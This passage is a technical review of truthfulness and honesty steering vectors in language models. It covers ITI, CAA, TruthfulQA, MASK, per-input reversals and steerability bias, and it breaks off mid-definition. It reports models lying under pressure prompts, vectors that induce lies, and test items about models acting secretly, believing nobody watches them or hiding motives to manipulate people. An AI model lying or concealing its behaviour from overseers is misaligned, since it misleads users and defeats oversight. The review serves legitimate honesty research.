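# Input-dependent reliability and off-target effects of truthfulness steering vectors

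## Steering vectors and the claim of one honesty mechanism

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, to change how it behaves. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change. Researchers have built steering vectors for positive sentiment, refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and truthfulness. Truthfulness is an attractive target because a model will often answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another, so a small, well-placed change to its activations might produce the correct answer.

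Some of the results could lead readers to the broader conclusion that a language model has one process that controls whether it is honest, and that a steering vector acts on that process.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, uses 8,192 numbers per token and has 80 layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is that token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the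 process.

Because each layer works by adding to the model's activations, anyone with access to those activations can add to them too. A list of 8,192 numbers marks a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If the points for true statements tend to lie in one region and the points for false statements in another, the direction from the false region to the true one is related to truth. This work needs open models, because companies that offer a model only through an interface do not expose its activations.

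Each layer has a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately, and attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head works in its own smaller space, and the layer then maps the head's output back to full size and adds it to the residual stream.

### The difference-of-means recipe

The commonest way to make a steering vector needs no training. For truthfulness it goes like this:

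1. Take a set of questions, each with true and false answers.
2. Run the model on each question together with one of its answers, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
3. Average the activations from the true answers, average those from the false answers, and subtract the false average from the true one.
4. While the model answers new questions, multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the activation at the same layer, token after token.

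In symbols,

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} a_L(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} a_L(j), \qquad x' = x + \lambda v$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the texts with true and false answers, $a_L(i)$ is the recorded activation of text $i$ at layer $L$, $x$ is an activation during generation and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the true answers averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The vector would be (2, 0), and at strength 1.5 every steered token would have 3 more in its first number and the same second number as before. A negative strength pushes the other way. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topic. It keeps everything that differs between them on average, whether or not the difference has to do with truth.

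Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the recipe to attention heads. Their starting point was a gap in LLaMA-7B, an early open model: simple classifiers reading its activations could tell true answers from false ones far more often (a 40% difference) than the model itself answered truthfully. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from the TruthfulQA benchmark, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained one classifier, or probe, per head. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) therefore steers only the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the setting the researchers chose:

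$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ in its own low-dimensional space, and $z_h'$ is the shifted output, which the layer maps back to the residual stream's dimension and adds to the stream. The direction $\theta$ runs from the average false activation to the average true one and is zero for every head outside the chosen set. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so the strength $\alpha$ is in units of standard deviations.

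Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is simpler. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, cited in later work as Rimsky) used two-option multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending with the letter of the wanted answer and once with the other letter, and the researchers recorded the residual stream at that letter. They averaged the difference between the two recordings over all pairs to get the vector, then added it at a single layer, at every token after the user's prompt. Layer 13 worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat.

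Of their seven target behaviours, the closest to truthfulness was hallucination, the invention of facts. On 50 test questions with the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the hallucinating answer was 0.42 at strength −1, 0.54 without steering and 0.78 at strength +1. These are averages, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of one such vector varies widely from input to input. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, mostly on behaviours other than truthfulness.

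Steering strengths are not comparable across papers because they use different scales. CAA multiplies the raw difference vector by a coefficient, ITI measures strength in standard deviations, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) scales the steering vector to the norm of the activation it is added to.

### Truthfulness, honesty and their tests

Truthfulness is whether a model's statements are true, and honesty is whether they match the model's beliefs. A model that wrongly learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and answers "Sydney", is wrong but honest. If the same model is instructed to mislead and answers "Canberra", its answer is true but dishonest. Most research on truthfulness steering measures truthfulness, but people often draw conclusions about honesty from it.

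*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the standard test of truthfulness. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would have a perfect truth rate. The test therefore also measures informativeness, the share of answers that tell the reader something relevant to the question. A human participant's answers were true 94% of the time, and both true and informative 87% of the time. For the best model of 2021, the figures were 58% and 21%.

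Human grading is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on human verdicts to label answers true or false, and another to judge informativeness. The truth judge agreed with human graders on 90 to 96% of answers from models it had not seen. More recent work often uses a pair of fine-tuned Llama 2 7B judges from the Allen Institute for AI. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these judges and takes the truth rate multiplied by the informativeness rate as its main metric, since a model can raise its truth rate without being informative by answering "I don't know".

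According to the abstract of the ITI paper, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Those figures are the product of the truthful and informative rates; the truth rate alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, where the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B with directions from 5% of the questions, the product rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, but multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, so the model ranked true answers above false ones hardly more often than before.

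The main test for honesty is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to be taken as true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the paper uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie.

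Each of the 1,500 examples centres on a factual proposition, for instance that the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where the truth is inconvenient. It then gets the question three times in neutral form, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. A second language model works out which version of the proposition each reply commits to, and a program compares the two. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt:

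- known facts
- facts that the prompt itself supplies in private
- doubling down on an earlier falsehood
- fabricated statistics
- continuing a draft that contains falsehoods
- generating disinformation

Where the prompt supplies the facts, the test asks no neutral questions and takes those facts as the belief.

MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies, so a model that lied in 30% of cases, evaded in 40% and told the truth in 30% would score 70%. The automated pipeline matched hand labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples, and when the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its replies matched the pipeline's verdict in 83.6% of cases. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so a reply that leaves out the damaging fact may not count as a lie.

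The early-2025 models in the study lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). This is good evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest, and that a higher score on a truthfulness test can reflect knowledge alone.

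### What is at stake

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) provides the strongest support so far for the idea of a general honesty control. It uses 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B has made a mistake at work and an affected user asks about it. One version of the instructions tells the model to report the mistake truthfully, and the other tells it to deflect. Herbster and colleagues fitted a single honesty direction to the activations behind the two kinds of reply. This direction was close to the difference between the average activations for each kind, and they steered only the tokens whose activations fell on its dishonest side.

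The better of Herbster and colleagues' two methods raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. The same direction also helped an auditing agent uncover behaviours that models had been trained to conceal, and it restored honesty in a version of the model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Herbster and colleagues do not claim to have found a single mechanism, and they allow that one vector may not be enough for some threats. But the direction came from 50 workplace confessions and also worked in a party game, which suggests that it captures something general.

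Whether a model has one honesty mechanism matters because nobody can test it on every input it will meet. Suppose a developer has a vector that stops a model lying on MASK and in Among Us, and wants to know whether the steered model would lie about a fault in code it wrote, in a situation no test covered. If one process governs honesty everywhere, controlling that process in the tests is evidence about the untested case. If different kinds of lying depend on different processes, the tests are evidence mainly about the kinds of lies they contain.

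### Reading, pushing and use

"The model has an honesty direction" can mean three things: a probe can detect honesty along the same direction in every domain, adding one vector makes the model more honest in every domain, or the model itself relies on the direction to produce answers in every domain. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one does not necessarily establish the others.

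Reading truthfulness from a model's activations is the easiest part to establish. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statement and several kinds of lying at once, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. This gave a single direction with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain, which shows that the information is present. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case where a probe recovered the truth perfectly, yet adding directions of that kind at small doses produced no ordered change in the model's answers. This was a weak test, because the unsteered model never answered truthfully in those trials, so only an increase in truthful answers could have shown up.

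Steering can fail even where detection works well. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93 (the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer). Adding this direction should have made the model lie. By a loose criterion it did so on all eight facts tested, but the outputs were nonsense, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. By a stricter criterion, which counted only specific, plausible false answers, the model lied on none of them. Eight facts is a small sample, though the result was the same at every layer and steering strength.

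Sadeghi and Becker explain why the two can diverge. With $\Delta\mu$ for the difference of means and $\Sigma$ for the spread of activations within each class, the best linear probe, under standard assumptions, points along

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

so it discounts any dimension in which answers of the same class scatter widely. Suppose true and false answers differ by 2 units along a noisy axis with variance 4, and by 0.2 units along a quiet axis with variance 0.0025. The probe gives the noisy axis a weight of 0.5 and the quiet axis a weight of 80. That is sensible for telling the classes apart. As a push, it moves the model almost entirely along the axis where true and false answers hardly differ.

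On TruthfulQA, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did, when both degraded unrelated text equally. ITI showed the same pattern in 2023 on LLaMA-7B, where the probe direction raised the product score from 30.5% to 34.8% and the difference of means raised it to 42.3%.

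The hardest claim to show is that the model uses the direction to produce its answers, and the argument about untested inputs depends on that claim. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a readable signal may be a by-product with no causal link to the output, so reading and steering together are a stricter test than either alone. Even when both succeed, the steering result shows only that the later layers respond to the added vector, not that the model's position along that direction determines the answer when nobody intervenes. For example, a vector could raise a MASK score by making the model reluctant to play the role the prompt assigns, and that reluctance need not be what separates truth from lies in an ordinary run. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand how ITI works inside the model.

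Ying and colleagues tested the causal effect of their general direction in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one of the same type (by 0.05 on average, in log-probability). The general direction reduced it by 0.07. They conclude that such directions "may not participate in a causal mechanism" behind truthful output. They also offer an alternative explanation, that the questions tested only factual knowledge while the general direction also captures variation related to sycophancy. The effects are small under either explanation.

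## How one vector's effect varies and reverses across inputs

Most steering results are averages over a test set. Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination vector could have produced its average shift by changing the model's response to every question a little, or by changing most responses a lot and some in the opposite direction. The difference matters to anyone using a truthfulness vector, because a user gets a single answer, not the average. It also matters to the claim that models have one honesty mechanism, because a vector acting on such a mechanism should shift responses to nearly all inputs in the same direction.

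### Measuring the effect on one input

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a two-option question, let $y_+$ be the letter of the answer the researcher wants and $y_-$ the other letter. The logit difference on input $x$ is

$$m_{LD}(x) = \text{Logit}(y_+) - \text{Logit}(y_-)$$

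A positive value means that the model prefers the target answer. Softmax divides both options by the same total, so the number stays the same with log-probabilities in place of logits, which is how Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, write it. Counting only the two options, the probability of the target answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_{LD}}}$$

The target answer has a probability of 50% at a logit difference of 0, 73% at 1, 98% at 4 and 99% at 5. Raising the logit difference by one therefore adds 23 percentage points when the model is undecided, but only about one point when it is already confident. As a result, the averages of probabilities that Panickssery and colleagues used give little weight to inputs on which the model starts out confident. Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference partly because it avoids the softmax and so should respond more linearly to changes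 in the activations.

They measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5 in steps of 0.5. Plotted against strength, these values form the propensity curve. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that fits the curve best by least squares:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)\,(m_i - \bar m)}{\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i$$

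where $m_i$ is the logit difference at strength $\lambda_i$. The short form on the right holds because the seven strengths average zero and their squares add up to 7. A steerability of 2 means that each extra unit of strength adds about 2 to the logit difference. Researchers can fit the line to the average curve of a whole dataset or to the curve of one question. If the slope for a question is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the target answer there, and the question is an anti-steerable input.

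The slope summarizes a curve that need not be straight. When Tan and colleagues plotted the error of the fitted line against its slope for every example in 13 datasets, the error was often larger than the slope. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference rises evenly from −3 at strength −1.5 to 0 without steering, then falls evenly to −0.6 at strength +1.5. The steerability is +0.8, which looks like success, but every positive strength makes the target answer less likely than it is without steering.

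*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure, the share of inputs where steering lowers the logit difference. This avoids fitting a line, but the result can depend on the steering strength chosen.

### Ten invented questions

Suppose a researcher adds a truthfulness vector while a model answers ten two-option questions, with the true answer as the target. The numbers below are invented.

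| Question | Unsteered logit difference | Shift from steering | Steered logit difference | Answer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | false → true |
| 2 | −2.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 | false → false |
| 3 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 | true → true |
| 4 | −0.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 | false → true |
| 5 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +2.7 | true → true |
| 6 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −1.1 | false → false |
| 7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | true → true |
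| 8 | +2.1 | −0.4 | +1.7 | true → true |
| 9 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | true → false |
| 10 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.1 | false → false |

The vector pushed the model away from the truth on three of the ten questions, but its mean shift of +0.55 would make it look effective if reported alone.

The share of reversals depends on the mean shift relative to the spread. The standard deviation of these shifts is about 1.0, nearly twice the mean, and a normal distribution with that mean and spread would have about 29% of inputs below zero. Increasing the steering strength does not reduce the share of reversals as long as the shifts grow in proportion to it. Doubling the strength doubles all ten shifts, so the mean rises to +1.1, question 10 moves by −2.4, and three of the ten questions still shift in the wrong direction.

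A reversed shift doesn't always turn a true answer false. Of the three reversed questions, only question 9 changes from true to false. Question 8 keeps its true answer with a smaller margin, and the model already had question 10 wrong. Seven questions moved towards the truth, but only the answers to questions 1 and 4 became true. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but nobody could tell from those figures that the vector pushed three of the ten questions in the wrong direction.

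### Forty datasets and two models

Tan and colleagues describe their study as the first to analyse steerability example by example. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets. Most came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 for each of more than 100 traits and behaviours. They picked three datasets at random from each persona category, then added the sycophancy, AI-risk and TruthfulQA datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used.

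In a typical persona question, the model reads a statement, such as that it could pursue its goals better by working in secret. It then says whether it would make such a statement by choosing between Yes and No, which are labeled A and B. Yes is the target answer in this example because the dataset is about whether the model believes that no humans are watching it.

The researchers used Contrastive Activation Addition and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. For each dataset, they used 40% of the questions to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. The best layer hardly varied between datasets, so they fixed it at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen. The overall trends stayed the same when they recomputed steerability over narrower ranges of strength. The test questions had the same source and format as the questions used to compute the vector,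 so the conditions were favourable for steering.

Even so, steerability varied widely between inputs for every behaviour, and the range always included negative values. Where the typical steerability was high, the values formed one wide peak, as in the dataset on whether the model would accept having its goal changed to a neutral one. Where it was low, the values more often formed two separate peaks, as in the dataset on preferring short-term reward. In some of those datasets one of the peaks lay below zero, and in several almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. On such a dataset, the direction of the vector's effect on a given input is hardly more predictable than chance, even if the average effect is positive.

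To check whether they had steered some datasets at the wrong layer, the researchers repeated the layer search on the ten least steerable datasets for each model. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Gadgil and colleagues searched for the best layer for each question rather than for each dataset, using the same two models and 13 of the same datasets, none of them about truthfulness. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, which has 40. Steering each question at its own best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

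Those gains are partly a result of the selection itself, because the highest of 32 or 40 values for a question cannot be lower than the value at one fixed layer, and some of the excess must be luck. A better test is to choose the layer in advance. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt alone, and steering at the predicted layer also beat steering at the fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in training. Some of the variation between inputs therefore comes from the layer where the vector is added. A weak or reversed effect at layer 13 does not prove that the model lacks a usable representation of the behaviour for that question.

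### TruthfulQA among the forty

Only one of the 40 datasets, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness, and Tan and colleagues do not discuss its result separately. Their appendix plots list datasets roughly from most to least steerable. In the plot of per-input results, TruthfulQA is 24th of the 38 datasets listed, between datasets on subscribing to Hinduism and to utilitarianism. Sycophancy, which is closely related to dishonesty, is 30th.

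This makes truthfulness a middling to weak target for this kind of vector. It is not among the ten least steerable datasets for either model, while the sycophancy questions are among the ten least steerable for Llama. Every behaviour had some negative values, including TruthfulQA, so the truthfulness vector made the true answer less likely on at least some of its questions. Tan and colleagues do not say in the text how many, and the captions of the per-input plots do not name the model. The "almost half" figure should not be assumed to hold for truthfulness, because they report it for several datasets at the bottom of the range.

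### Answers that are easier to steer towards

Tan and colleagues suspected that vectors with many anti-steerable inputs had captured something other than the intended behaviour. To see whether question format explained the reversals, they grouped the test questions by which letter marked the target answer and, for the persona datasets, also by whether the target was Yes or No. If the vector acted only on the behaviour, the groups should have had about the same average steerability.

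In many datasets, a steering vector's effect depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or on whether it was Yes or No. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the target answer was under B, while the vector for a model's awareness of being a text-only system worked better when it was under A. Across datasets, steering towards Yes was generally easier than steering towards No, with many exceptions, but neither A nor B was easier overall. These two features explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

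Researchers use the term steerability bias when a vector's effect depends on features such as which letter marks the target answer. This bias can make the effect vary and reverse across inputs, regardless of what the questions are about. Suppose a vector has a steerability of +3 when the target answer is under B and −1 when it is under A, and half of the test questions have the target under each letter. The average is +1, which suggests that the vector works, but the distribution has peaks at +3 and −1, and half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

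Steerability bias differs from the ordinary position bias of language models, which is a preference for, say, option A regardless of the question. Position bias adds the same constant to the logit difference at every steering strength, which shifts the propensity curve up or down without changing its slope. Calibration, the standard correction, estimates this constant and subtracts it, so it cannot remove a difference in slopes.

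Balancing the training data did not remove it either. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, so that the target answer was under A in half of the training pairs and under B in the other half. The arithmetic behind this precaution is simple. Call the part of a pair's activation difference that comes from the behaviour $b$ and the part that comes from the letter $l$. Pairs with the target under A contribute $b + l$ and pairs with the target under B contribute $b - l$, so

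$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + l) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - l) = b$$

and the letter drops out, provided that its contribution has the same size in both halves. But steerability depends on the vector and also on what the later layers do with it. The vector arrives before the model has committed itself to a letter. Later layers have to turn a push towards the behaviour into a higher score for A on one question and for B on the next, according to which letter carries the matching answer. Balanced training data put no constraint on whether they do this equally well for both letters.

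Tan and colleagues expect that there are other steerability biases nobody has looked for yet. The option letter and the Yes/No split are easy to check because the researchers control them. TruthfulQA's options are candidate answers rather than Yes and No, but its true and false answers may differ in ways that are harder to randomise than a letter.

### Changing the system or user prompt

People will rarely use a steering vector with the prompts that produced it. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding an instruction for or against the target behaviour, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) or at the start of the user's message. For TruthfulQA, the instruction was that the model always responds truthfully or always untruthfully. They extracted a vector under one kind of prompt and applied it under another, in four combinations.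 Two combined a vector from the neutral prompt with a user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The other two combined a vector from a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour with a user message that did the opposite.

To score the transfer, they divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector made under the test prompt itself:

$$s_{rel} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

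$v_A$ and $v_B$ are the vectors made under prompts A and B, and $D_B$ is the test set under prompt B. A value of 1 means that $v_A$ does as well as $v_B$ on $D_B$. All the vectors were rescaled to the same length, since otherwise a longer vector would look better just because of its length.

The vectors carried over fairly well to the new prompt. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen (1 would mean an identical ordering). Steerability fell on average, more so in Qwen. The effects varied no more between inputs than before, and may have varied slightly less, probably because they were smaller.

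Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved alike. Relative steerability fell as the gap in unsteered logit difference between two prompts widened, with rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on the same problem, summarises this as vectors generalising best when the model already shows the target behaviour without steering. The correlations don't support a claim that strong, because they are weak and measure how similarly the model behaves under two prompts, not whether it already shows the target behaviour.

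Even if the relationship is weak, it is unfavourable for honesty. A developer would normally build a truthfulness vector from neutral questions but would need it most when a prompt pushes the model to mislead, and the unsteered model behaves differently on those prompts. Tan and colleagues raise the same concern about steering in general, since its purpose is to produce behaviour that the model does not already show.

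The prompt tests also bear on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each basic concept as one direction that is the same everywhere in activation space. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on the kind of input it came from shows only that the model is roughly linear there. A single direction for truth would also have to work on very different inputs. Vectors from 40 datasets usually kept some of their effect under new instructions but often lost part of it, which is modest evidence for shared directions and against the idea that one vector captures a whole concept.

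### From answer letters to written answers

Tan and colleagues measured steering only through the logits of answer letters. They justify this by noting that the two option letters consistently had the highest logits of any tokens. They also cite Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the text after the letter usually agreed with the option chosen and that multiple-choice results were generally consistent with free-form ones. This may hold less well for truthfulness, since Li and colleagues' steering improved written answers far more than multiple-choice accuracy. Their multiple-choice test scored whole answers rather than letters, but it shows that the two kinds of measurement can give different results. A question that is anti-steerable as a choice between A and B may therefore behave differently when the model writes a sentence.

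The evidence is also limited by the models' age and size, since Llama 2 dates from 2023, Qwen 1.5 dates from early 2024, and both are small. Some of the results extend further. Tan and colleagues compared the average steerability of the datasets across four models, adding Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, and found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.93 between pairs of models. A behaviour that was hard to steer in one model was usually hard to steer in the others, including the 70-billion-parameter model. They take this as a sign that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, and suggest that different models may organise concepts in similar ways. Shared quirks of the questions would produce the same correlations, since every model was tested with the same wording and answer format.

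The comparison of averages also doesn't show whether the same share of inputs reverses in larger models. The only figures on spread compare Llama and Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two models' variance in steerability across inputs was about 0.47. The models were therefore less alike in how unreliable a vector was than in how well it worked on average.

Braun and colleagues (2025) also found that steering had a positive effect on average, but that the effect varied widely and often reversed. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resist steering at ordinary strengths, meaning that the logit difference does not move appreciably in either direction. The paper calls these prompts anti-steerable, a term Tan and colleagues use for reversals, so the two figures can't be added or compared. At a strength of 8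 the logit difference almost always moved, but the output often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

The same paper lists the best "direction accuracy" that any vector reached on each of five datasets, with values from 65.7% to 77.1%. This is apparently the share of prompts on which the vector shifted the model in the intended direction. The datasets cover self-awareness, coordination with other AIs and short-term reward, not truthfulness. In four of the five, the best vector was built for a different behaviour. For short-term reward, it was a vector for accepting a more dangerous goal, which was nearly at right angles to the dataset's own vector (cosine similarity −0.09). These results suggest that a vector's label is a poor guide to what it does.

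*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether steering will succeed in free-form text. It was trained on a collection of 1.4 million steered generations, covering 150 concepts and each labeled with its outcome. The classifier bases its predictions on how the vector's effect spreads through the layers and over the first few tokens of the answer. On concepts not seen in training, it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, a score between 0 and 1 that averages performance over the possible outcomes. Success therefore varies across written answers, and the first tokens already carry part of the information needed to predict it. The classifier still makes many wrong predictions, so a developer could not rely on it to switch steering off whenever it was about to fail.

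*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) provides the closest test for honesty on recent models. Clark contrasted prompts that told the model it was honest with prompts that told it it was dishonest, then tested steering on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with another value. To score well, a method must move the model's choice towards honesty at a positive strength and away from it at the same negative strength. Vectors made by simple subtraction failed entirely. Clark's own method, which trains a small adapter on the model's weights, scored 6.9 times as high as a plain honesty prompt on the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B. On larger models, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting point of the training.

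Clark's training signal does not determine which sign makes the model more honest. Depending on the random seed, a strength of +1 can increase or decrease honesty, so a small set of labelled examples is needed to tell which. This ambiguity is harmless if the sign is the same for all inputs, but Tan and colleagues' results show that the sign of a fixed vector's effect often varies between inputs. The dilemmas also measure whether a model endorses honest conduct, not whether its own statements match what it believes.

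Simple subtraction failed in Clark's test, whereas Herbster and colleagues succeeded with a single honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B. These results do not contradict each other, because the models differ in size by a factor of about 70 and the tests have little in common. But Herbster and colleagues' gain on MASK is a net figure. It would be the same if steering had turned no honest reply into a lie, or if it had done so in 5% of cases and repaired correspondingly more of the others. Counting the replies that changed in each direction would distinguish these cases, and requires only the verdicts on each example before and after steering.

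## Why a vector moves some inputs the wrong way

The difference-of-means recipe averages over example pairs, and an average hides any disagreement between them. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and activations consist of only two numbers. In 75 pairs, the activation for the true answer differs from the one for the false answer by (1, 0). In the other 25 the difference is (−1, 0), because the model happens to represent truth the other way round for that kind of question. The steering vector is the mean of all 100 differences:

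$$v = 0.75\,(1, 0) + 0.25\,(-1, 0) = (0.5,\ 0)$$

A steering vector computed as the mean difference between true and false answers points in the direction that most of the pairs share. Suppose that direction leads from false to true for 75 of 100 questions and from true to false for the other 25, with differences of equal size. At strength 1, the vector moves the 75 questions half the distance from false to true, and the other 25 just as far in the wrong direction. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because 10,000 pairs with the same split have the same mean.

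A different set of examples gives the same vector. Suppose half of the differences are (0.5, 0.87) and the other half are (0.5, −0.87). Each still has a length of about 1, and the mean is still (0.5, 0) because the second numbers cancel out, but the vector now moves every question partly towards truth. The vector alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it will fail on a quarter of the questions or on none of them.

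### Seven ways to write the training prompts

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues examined the individual differences behind vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their questions came from the Model-Written Evaluations, as did most of Tan and colleagues'. None of the datasets tests whether the model's answers are true, although one tests whether it would hide its motives to manipulate people. Braun and colleagues built each vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions.

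They wrote the training prompts in seven ways by combining three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. (The eighth combination has none of the three, so the two prompts in a pair would be identical.)

All seven prompt types moved the model towards the target behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. But about a third of the test questions shifted the wrong way, ranging from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, the mean shift in logit difference was between 2.12 and 3.15, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions shifted the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half did, and the mean shift was negative for some prompt types. A random direction unrelated to the behaviour would also shift about half of the questions the wrong way, so many of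 these shifts may be noise around an effect of zero.

The seven vectors for one behaviour often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the lowest value is not far above chance. The lowest similarities were between vectors from prompts with a filled-in letter and vectors from prompts without one, probably because the model computes different things when it chooses a letter than when it writes the token after it.

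Despite this, a dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which expands on the paper, concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour and much less on the wording of the prompts. The experiment supports this only in part, because all seven vectors came from the same questions and a flaw in those questions would affect all of them.

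### Directional agreement and separability

Two measurements on the training activations go some way to explaining why datasets differ. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation for the target answer to question $i$ minus the activation for the other answer. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

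The average cosine is 1 if all the differences point the same way. It is 0.5 in both invented examples above. In the first, 75 cosines are +1 and 25 are −1, and in the second, every cosine is 0.5. A researcher therefore has to look at the whole distribution of cosines to see whether some differences point the opposite way or they only scatter sideways.

The separability index, $d'$, measures how far apart the two classes of activation lie along the line through their means. Each activation is projected onto that line, which gives it a single position $p$:

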